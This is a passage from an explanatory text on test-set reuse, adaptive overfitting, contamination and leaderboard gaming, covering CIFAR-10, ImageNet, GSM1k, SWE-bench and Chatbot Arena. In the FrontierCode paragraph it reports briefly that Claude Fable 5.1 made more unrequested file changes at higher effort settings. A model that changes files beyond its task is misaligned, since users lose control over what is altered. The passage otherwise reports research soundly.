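On a leaderboard that ranks by average error, model 3 sets no record, so the Ladder would reveal nothing about it. But model 3 is the best model for a reader who cares only about task 2, so a leaderboard for such readers has to reveal model 3's score. As the number of tasks rises, many more submissions can be best under some weighting of the tasks, and each score revealed gives more information about the test set.

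Allouah and Duchi calculate how large a test set must be to give the best score so far, to a fixed accuracy, under any weighting of d criteria:

- If d stays fixed as the number of submissions k grows, the test set needs to grow only like log k, as it does for one criterion.
- If d is at least a certain multiple of log k, the test set must grow like √k.
- Between these cases, the cost of adaptivity rises exponentially with d.

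Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but makes √k about 32 times larger. The √k rate is also the best possible when every submission must be scored accurately, so with enough criteria, tracking only the best model, as the Ladder does, no longer improves on that rate. Since log k is small even for huge k, a few criteria may be enough to reach this point. But the theorem does not specify the multiple of log k, so we cannot use it to determine whether a benchmark with ten tasks is at risk.

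Hiding the scores and naming only the winner does not remove the problem, but limiting the comparisons helps. If readers can rank models on one task at a time but cannot combine tasks, the √k factor appears only when there are about as many tasks as submissions.

Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a model's results only if they clearly improve on earlier ones under at least one permitted weighting of the criteria, and it adds random noise to its comparisons and to the results it releases. It still needs a very large test set when there are many criteria, as any method must according to their lower bound.

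They tested the danger with a version of the voting attack on stored results from four language-model benchmarks. They chose two models with different strengths and built thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigned every question to one of the two models. They submitted the routers, kept those that did well, and built a final router that sent each question to the model most of the kept routers had chosen. One version of the leaderboard showed a result only when a router set a new record for the overall score. The other showed a router's results on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all the tasks and better on at least one.

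Allouah and Duchi split each benchmark's questions into a part that the attack could use repeatedly and a part that it could not. They call the final router a false winner if it ranks first among the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the others. The table gives the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner.

| Benchmark | Results on every task | Overall score only |
|---|---|---|
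| HELM Capabilities | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| LiveBench | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| HELM Lite | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1.000 | 0.612 |
| **Average** | **0.952** | **0.485** |

The final router did not rank first on the fresh questions in any trial. The rate of 0.485 for a single score is weak evidence against the Ladder, because this leaderboard revealed every new record, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required a margin of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 0.084 with one score but only to 0.668 with results on every task. A larger margin prevents more false winners but also hides more genuine improvements.

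These were constructed attacks, with 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the others, so they do not measure how much developers overfit in ordinary work. Few developers would submit thousands of random routers, but they do have commercial reasons to look good in rankings, as selective reporting on the language-model leaderboard Chatbot Arena shows. Allouah and Duchi say that measuring overfitting in ordinary development would require tracing which comparisons guided later models, then checking whether the gains persist on fresh test data.

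## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: new test sets after years of reuse

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are two public collections of labelled photographs. By 2018 researchers had used both heavily for almost ten years, with no limit on how often they could compute their scores. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) checked earlier results by scoring 30 published models on about 2,000 new images. Their 2019 paper, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, extended the check to 34 CIFAR-10 models and more than 60 ImageNet models.

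CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The usual version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Its official test labels are secret, so most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, and many researchers also tune their models on them. Recht and colleagues therefore rebuilt the validation set, since it serves as ImageNet's test set in practice.

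### Rebuilding the test sets

CIFAR-10's creators took its images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines returned for about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues found the keyword for each CIFAR-10 image in that collection. The keywords mattered because some classes had an unusual mix of them. The most common keyword for "airplane", for example, was "stealth bomber". One researcher took the role of the students who had labelled the original images and picked about 9,000 unused pictures under the same keywords. A second researcher discarded the unclear ones. The team then drew about 2,000 images in the original keyword proportions and removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 images.

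For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied almost all the validation images. They looked mostly for pictures from the year after ImageNet's collection ended and gathered 208,145 candidates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, viewed grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. The grids also contained old validation images, so the researchers could choose 10,000 new images with a spread of selection frequencies in each class similar to that of the old ones. They ran no models on either new test set until they had finished building it.

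### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
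| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

No CIFAR-10 model moved more than four places. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one, with both in per cent:

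CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so the accuracy gaps between stronger and weaker models grew on the new images. In the 2018 study, the best model's lead over a standard ResNet grew from about 4 percentage points to 8.

### Why a drop does not prove overfitting

Recht and colleagues split the fall in a model's accuracy into three parts:

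fall in accuracy = adaptive overfitting + distribution shift + sampling error

Sampling error is too small to explain the falls. With 10,000 new images, it is at most about 1 point either way at 95% confidence. The other two parts are impossible to separate for a single model, but comparing older and newer models helps. Developers of newer models had more past test scores to learn from, so adaptive overfitting should have inflated their models' scores most. The invented figures below illustrate this.

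| | Older model A | Newer model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| New test set, if B's developers had exploited the old one | 86% | 87% | 1 point |
| New test set, if its images are simply harder | 80% | 89% | 9 points |

Both models lose accuracy in either case, but B's lead shrinks only if its developers had exploited the old test set. When real models were evaluated on the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, the leads grew.

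The growing leads do not necessarily mean that newer models cope better with unfamiliar images. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a normal curve, an accuracy corresponds to a number of standard deviations on that curve. Making all the images equally harder then subtracts the same amount from every classifier. For CIFAR-10, subtracting 0.46 works well:

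- ResNet-110: 93.5% corresponds to 1.51, and 1.51 − 0.46 = 1.05, or 85.3%. Its actual new score was 85.2%.
- PyramidNet: 98.4% corresponds to 2.14, and 2.14 − 0.46 = 1.68, or 95.4%. Its actual new score was 95.5%.

PyramidNet's lead therefore doubles, although the increase in difficulty is the same for both classifiers. Its accuracy on the old images was too close to 100% to reflect its full advantage. On ImageNet, the corresponding shift is 0.36 for PNASNet and 0.31 for AlexNet, so the newer model's lead shrank slightly on this scale. This could be a sign of mild overfitting, or the new images may vary more in difficulty.

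Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison would miss overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount. Another of their experiments provides some evidence against this. They moved the old CIFAR-10 test images into the training set, retrained models, and tested them on former training images. A design that suited only the 10,000 official test images should have done worse on these, but a VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on five such sets, against 93.6% on the official test set and 84.9% on the new images. The experiment is not conclusive, because developers also tune their models to fit the training images well.

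### What made the new images harder

The cause of the drop on CIFAR-10 is still unclear. About 8% of the original test images had a near-copy in the training set, but Recht and colleagues calculate that this explains less than 1 percentage point of the drop. They asked nine graduate students to label the images in each test set that were hardest for models, and on average the students did slightly better on the new images. A network they trained to distinguish old images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

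On ImageNet, the choice of images had a large effect. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, using pictures that more workers had selected.

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images that at least 70% of workers selected | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
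| The ten most-selected images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. The researchers checked all three new sets by hand for wrong labels, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. That gap is about as large as the range in accuracy among the convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and the small networks designed to match it.

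The matched set should have been about as hard as the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed that the matching went wrong because each selection frequency came from only about ten workers. They compare the problem to matching coins. Suppose one pile contains two-headed coins and another contains fair ones, and someone tosses each coin ten times. About one fair coin in 1,000 will land heads every time and seem to match the two-headed coins, but in ten more tosses it will probably land heads about five times.

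ImageNet's creators had already filtered out confusing pictures, but the new pool of Flickr candidates still contained many. A high selection frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr candidate than for an original image. In a simplified version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues show that the new set is a mixture. A share n / (n + α + β) of it has the intended selection frequencies and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool, where n is the number of workers per image and α and β describe the pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, only 10/14, or 71%, of the new set has the intended frequencies.

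Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder to recognise after all. After adjusting for this, they estimated the drop in accuracy at 3.6 ± 1.5 points instead of 11.7. A different statistical method gave 4.6 points. In their analysis, the slope of the line fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09.

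So most of the ImageNet drop came from how the new images were selected. After the correction, there is no longer evidence that newer models' leads grew, but the leads did not shrink either, and they should have if newer models had overfitted more. The remaining 3.6 points could include some overfitting common to all models, as well as distribution shift and noise that the correction missed, since some workers select images more readily than others. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, where two researchers chose the new images themselves.

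### Why reuse did so little damage

The voting attack on leaderboards showed that, in the worst case, a few thousand adaptive submissions can make a test score meaningless. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that real benchmarks remained useful longer partly because the models tested on them are so similar.

They measured how often two ImageNet models agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong about an image. The models' average accuracy was 75.6%. If two models with that accuracy made mistakes independently, they would both be right on 57.2% of images and both wrong on 6.0%, so they would agree on about 63%. Across all pairs of the 66 models, the agreement expected from their accuracies if mistakes were independent was 62%, but the models actually agreed on 85%.

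When models make similar mistakes, chance tends to push their test scores in the same direction, so one test set can reliably score more of them. For a test set of ImageNet's size, the standard calculation guarantees with 95% probability that the scores of up to 257,397 models are all within 1 percentage point of their true accuracy. With 85% agreement between models, Mania and colleagues can guarantee this for about four times as many. But because the margin of error depends on the logarithm of the number of models, the margin for a fixed number of models is only about 4% narrower.

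The limit rises to about 100 million models under the stronger assumption that every model gets the easy images right and that models make mistakes independently on the rest. Mistakes on the harder images are not independent in ImageNet, where all 66 models were wrong on 4.7% of the images. Mania and colleagues think this extra similarity probably makes the true limit higher still, but they do not prove it.

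These limits apply to models that researchers choose before seeing any scores. Mania and colleagues also prove a better guarantee for adaptive choices, but it requires all the models a researcher might have built in response to different scores to resemble a small enough collection. Nobody can list those models for a whole research field. The best evidence Mania and colleagues offer comes from an automated search for CIFAR-10 designs that used earlier results to guide later choices. Twenty models from that search agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been independent.

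Mania and colleagues do not know why the models are so similar or whether the same is true outside image classification. Similarity is probably only part of the explanation. Another part may be that researchers in effect apply the Ladder to their own work, as Blum and Hardt suggest, but the data from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet cannot show which matters more.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Overfitting in published models is hard to measure because nobody knows how often their developers consulted the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, avoided this problem by deliberately tuning models on test data. They point out that the practice is common. For instance, PyTorch's official ImageNet example keeps the model version that scores best on the validation images, which papers also use to report results.

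They tested eight models on each of five datasets. In each of 30 runs per model and dataset, they drew a new split and trained the model with 30 randomly chosen settings, which made 36,000 trained models in all. From the 30 candidates in each run, they picked the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. The inflation is the difference between these two candidates' test scores.

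The table's last two columns show how many of the eight models overtook a rival, based on average scores over the 30 runs. For the first, one model at a time was tuned on the test set and its rivals on the validation set. For the second, all were tuned on the test set.

| Dataset | Task | Test examples | Average inflation, in points | Overtook a rival: one test-tuned | Overtook a rival: all test-tuned |
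|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | Recognise digits turned into one-dimensional signals | about 736 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Recognise objects in photographs | about 11,040 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | Judge whether one text follows from another | about 509 | 1.8 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | Detect paraphrases | about 750 | 1.3 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | about 1,763 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 |

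The largest test set showed the least inflation, and the smallest showed the most. Of the 40 models, 18 overtook a rival when they alone were tuned on the test set, but only 2 did when every model was. Both had been nearly level with the rival they passed. The top model stayed the same on every dataset.

Tuning on the test set distorts a comparison between two models more when only one of them is tuned that way. With honest tuning, the language model BERT scored 67.9% on RTE and XLNet scored 68.5%. Tuning on the test set raised BERT to 69.6%, above the honestly tuned XLNet, but it also raised XLNet to 70.5%. When both models gain by similar amounts, most of the gain cancels out of the comparison.

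Tuning on the test set will not always raise models' scores by similar amounts. On RTE, it added 2.8 points to DistilBERT and only 1.3 to RoBERTa, although both had 30 settings to choose from. A laboratory that tried thousands of settings would gain more than one that tried 30. The stable rankings also depend on averaging over 30 runs. Within a single run, tuning everything on the test set reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models on average, depending on the dataset. That was still fewer than the 2.5 to 7.2 pairs that changed order from one run to another under honest tuning.

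Fregonara and colleagues note that inflation was smaller than the usual variation between runs for 35 of the 40 models. It can still do harm, because test tuning always favours the tuned model, whereas random variation can favour either side. Their random search was also a mild form of reuse, because it didn't use one score to decide what to try next. Researchers do, and Fregonara and colleagues expect that search methods that work this way could cause more overfitting.

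They also scored their CIFAR-10 models on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. Test-tuned models averaged 86.1% and honestly tuned ones 86.2%, so the benefit of test tuning had disappeared. The honestly tuned models had averaged 93.9% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so they lost nearly 8 points on the new ones. Nobody had chosen their settings by test score, so test tuning cannot explain the drop. But the model designs came from years of work on CIFAR-10, and this experiment cannot rule out overfitting at that stage.

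### Does the order hold for other kinds of images?

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the models' ranking held up much better than their scores. But Recht and colleagues had tried to make their new images as similar as possible to the old ones. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether better ImageNet models are also better for practical tasks with very different images. They retrained 19 models, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six other datasets and tuned each model extensively.

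Across all 19 models, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better results on the six collections. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, higher accuracy went with little or no improvement on four collections and larger gains on the other two, the protein and camera-trap images. The table shows how many points a model's score on each task (from 0 to 100) rose with each extra point of ImageNet accuracy.

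| Collection | Task | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Classify images of proteins in cells | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Identify animals photographed by automatic cameras | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Detect melanoma | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Identify plant diseases | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land in satellite images | 0.00 |

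Scores on the eye-disease task levelled off while there was still room for improvement. The winners of a Kaggle contest on the same images scored 0.936 on a measure where 1 is perfect, using extra data and several models combined. With extra data and more varied training images, Fang and colleagues got 0.896 from ResNet-50 and 0.890 from ResNet-152, although ResNet-152 is the better ImageNet model. Changing the training images alone could add about 0.03.

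Kornblith and others found that models that did better on ImageNet were also consistently better on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues later found that the images in all 12, like ImageNet's, came from the web. The large early advances, including the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, helped with many other kinds of images too. For later models, an ImageNet ranking is a reasonable guide to performance on similar web photographs, but a hospital choosing a model for eye scans would need to compare the candidates on eye scans.

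## Language-model benchmarks: fixed tests without fixed training data

Researchers who reported scores on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet mostly trained their models on the benchmark's own training images. Developers of large language models choose their own training data and rarely publish it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, for example, describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Only the test half of the split is still standard, so a language-model benchmark resembles DARPA's 1993 speech tests without the controlled condition. A higher score may come from a better method, more data, or data that contained the test.

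### Copies, paraphrases and practice

Suppose an arithmetic test includes this invented question: "Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 5. How many eggs are left?" A model's training data might contain any of the following.

| Training example | Relation to the test question | Contamination? |
|---|---|---|
| The same question with its answer, 19 | Copy | Yes |
| "Omar has four cartons of half a dozen eggs and drops five. How many are unbroken?" | Paraphrase | Yes |
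| "A shop has 7 shelves of 9 jars and sells 12. How many jars remain?" | Practice on the same kind of task | No |

Developers often remove training passages that share long runs of words with a test question. This catches copies but misses most paraphrases. Some also compare passages by meaning, but then they have to decide how similar a passage must be to a test question before they remove it.

Training a model on practice problems is legitimate, but it limits what a score can show. If a developer trains a model on a million problems in the style of one test, the score may accurately measure its skill at such problems but be a poor guide to its skill at other mathematics. When the training data are secret, outsiders can look only for the effects of these problems, not for the problems themselves.

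### GSM1k, a private counterpart of GSM8K

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a private counterpart, GSM1k, to find out whether models had learned the test problems rather than the arithmetic (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote 2,108 new ones that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem for which the answers differed. After a further review and a final selection to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, 1,205 problems remained.

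Three checks suggested that the two sets were about equally hard. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Zhang and colleagues tested models including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Phi between April and July 2024. In the latest version of the paper, the worst-affected models scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error of the difference is nearly 2 points, so chance could easily explain a gap of 2 or 3 points, but 8 is far too large. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems in almost every size and version, while the strongest models showed little or no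 gap. Even models with large gaps had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract calls the same figure a squared correlation, which would imply a stronger link.) But the Llemma models showed almost no gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, and Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps despite assigning the test text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems or used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release, which is adaptive overfitting.

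These results are dated, since the best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K by June 2024. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (November 2026) ran a newer check of the same kind with *NitiBench+*, a benchmark of Thai law. They published 498 cases and kept 500 similar ones secret. The scores of 13 models on the two sets differed by at most 0.16 points out of 10. Because these models came out before the public cases did, the small gap shows that the two sets are about equally hard, but not what would happen once developers could train on the public set.

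### SWE-bench Verified: construction and faulty tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task is based on a problem that a user reported and a programmer fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the user's report and the code as it stood before the fix. Its repaired code must pass two sets of hidden tests. One set failed before the original fix and passed after it, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

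The projects' programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so a different but correct fix can fail. One task required a warning message in exact words that the user's report never mentioned. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to remove such tasks. Ninety-three developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI picked 500 of the rest. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, up from 16% on the original, partly because the remaining tasks were easier.

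Many faults survived the screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. Most of the 82 had tests that required something the task description did not mention, such as a particular function name or an additional feature. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, but those that models solve routinely are less likely to have tests that fail correct fixes.

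### Evidence that models knew the fixes

OpenAI warned in 2024 that the tasks were probably already in the training data of models trained on web text. In 2026 it used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every task, over 15 turns, and all three reproduced details of some tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that a fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the task's description and its fix.

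OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model recalled. GPT-5 also had the answers and could have given hints, although another model checked the strongest cases for hints. The passage Claude quoted was old code that the fix had deleted, so Claude could have learned it from an earlier release of the software without training on the fix.

A model can also gain an advantage without memorising a fix. On one task, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later release of the software had added an option. The hidden tests required that option, but the task description did not explicitly specify it. In Kapoor and Narayanan's terms, this is temporal leakage, because the model had trained on text written after the moment the task recreates.

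### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. Anthropic was still reporting them in June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 95%, according to Digital Applied (2026). Fable 5 therefore failed only about 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. The score alone does not show whether it was good at guessing what programmers would do or already knew the fixes. Anthropic's September system card gives results for three other versions of SWE-bench but not for Verified.

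OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15% to 24% as unsolvable. The estimates measure different things, since OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI named no new replacement. Anthropic still reported 81.2% on SWE-Bench Pro in September.

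### Contamination, faulty scoring and saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Saturation, contamination and faulty scoring are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

| Problem | Effect on scores | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Raises the scores of models that trained on the test | Lower scores on matched new questions; models reproduce test material | New questions |
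| Faulty scoring | Lowers scores if correct answers fail, raises them if wrong answers pass | Experts disagree with the scorer | Repaired or deleted questions |
| Saturation | Squeezes strong models together near the maximum | Differences smaller than sampling error | Harder questions |

Faulty tests may have caused the apparent saturation of SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Contamination can hide these faults, because a model trained on the original fix can pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct fixes. GSM8K would have saturated even without contamination, since the strongest models did about as well on the private problems as on the public ones.

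### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models launched in 2023, has no fixed questions at all. A visitor types a prompt, compares the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

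1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400)).

A lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. No standard split could have prevented this selective reporting, because the site compares models live.

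Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could contribute to a score. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the reply from the site's operators, points out that this difference is within the margin of error. But a company that picks its best score benefits from such error. With margins like these, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high.

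The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent results for their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary but about 50 points from 20 in their main text. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive. New votes correct for luck but do not remove real differences between versions, such as the 38 points between two variants of another model that Singh and colleagues entered. LMArena considers it a benefit that companies can use the site to find their best model.

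The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked for the model developer Cohere, argue that only a few favoured companies knew they could test privately. LMArena replies that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could take part if there was capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to label its model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Readers would then know that the score might partly reflect luck, but not how the unpublished versions had scored.

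Companies also receive users' prompts from the site and can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions whose answers are graded by an AI, so the result may not carry over to human votes on the live site.

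### The same questions under different settings

Even when the test is fixed, the evaluator still chooses the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring code. These choices bring back many of the analyst degrees of freedom that a standard split was supposed to remove.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how a program that searches Thai law affected models' answers to legal questions. They gave 33 models the same 500 secret cases twice, first without the program and then with it. Three AI judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the marking scheme of the Thai bar examination. The table shows six of the models.

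| Model | From memory | With search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | +0.38 |
| Muse Ember | 3.97 | 6.03 | +2.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | +2.60 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 3.44 | 3.68 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 3.17 | 5.48 | +2.31 |
| Pathumma 8B Think | 1.71 | 1.46 | −0.25 |

Across all 33 models, the change ranged from −0.31 to +2.60 points. Search also changed the ranking. Muse Ember led DeepSeek from memory but trailed it with search, and Qwen overtook Gemma by a wide margin. Both settings are defensible, since a lawyer choosing an assistant with access to the statutes would want the scores in the second column, while a researcher studying what models remember would want those in the first.

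The number of attempts can matter even more. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task scores 50% with one attempt, but 97% if a task counts as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds. The gain is usually smaller, because a model tends to solve a given task nearly every time or hardly ever. Anthropic avoids this inflation in most of its results by averaging five attempts instead of taking the best.

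Scoring rules can penalise extra effort. FrontierCode, another programming benchmark, fails any solution that changes files outside the task, even if the change is useful. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest when Anthropic set it to medium effort, because it made more unrequested changes at higher settings.

Details that seem purely technical can also affect scores. Zhang and colleagues had to raise the default limit on answer length because it had cut some models off before they finished their calculations. The research group Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group significantly upgraded the software through which models work on the tasks in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

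### Hidden and renewed tests

Benchmark makers have four main ways to keep test questions out of training data, or to limit the damage when they get in.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test | Training on published questions | Leaks; errors that outsiders cannot find |
| Dated questions | Training on the questions, if the model's data end earlier | Uncertain cut-off dates; changing difficulty |
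| Regular replacement | Lasting benefit from old questions | Old and new scores are hard to compare |
| Reserve set | A long gap after a leak | The reserve runs out; old models need retesting |

Dating a benchmark's questions helps rule out that a model trained on them only if the developer knows when the training data end. ArXivMath takes new problems each month from recent mathematics papers. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% on the June 2026 set without tools, but Anthropic says the model's training data may include papers from that month and that it has not checked. The set had only 49 problems, so the score has a standard error of about 4 points.

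NitiBench+ combines a hidden test with a reserve. Akarajaradwong and colleagues started with 1,670 cases from Thai court decisions and did the following:

1. They chose 500 cases for the secret test, 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law.
2. They chose 498 more by the same method, made sure that none shared a question with a test case, and published them with their answers.
3. They kept the other 672 in reserve to replace the test if it leaks.
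4. They put a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for and filter out, in every published file.
5. They run new models on the secret test themselves and compare the results with scores on the public cases.

If a model does much better on the public cases than on the secret ones, it has probably trained on the public cases. Training on a leaked copy of the secret test would instead raise its score on the secret cases, and a model that had trained on both sets might show no gap at all. The comparison also cannot show whether a model has trained on the original court decisions, because both sets are drawn from those decisions and the official answers are extracts from them.

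Organisers also have to send their secret questions to the developer when a model runs on the developer's servers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 13 models this way. Zhang and colleagues did the same with GSM1k, on the assumption that companies do not usually train on such queries. The ARC Prize Foundation, however, declined to run its private reasoning test on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

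When a test is secret, outsiders also cannot check whether the official answers are right, look for duplicates, rerun the scoring or find out which questions separate two closely ranked models. The search service for NitiBench+ and the code that runs the test are also unreleased, so nobody else can reproduce the search setting exactly, even on the public cases. Larson and Leach could count the wrong labels in RVL-CDIP only because the data were public, and the independent audit of SWE-Bench Pro was likewise possible only because its data were public.

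One compromise is to keep a test secret for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three open models from different families reached 95%. The NitiBench+ team could similarly publish the old test whenever a set from the reserve replaces it. Outsiders could then check past rankings, though only after people had already relied on them.

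## From the UCI repository to ImageNet: comparability and new ideas

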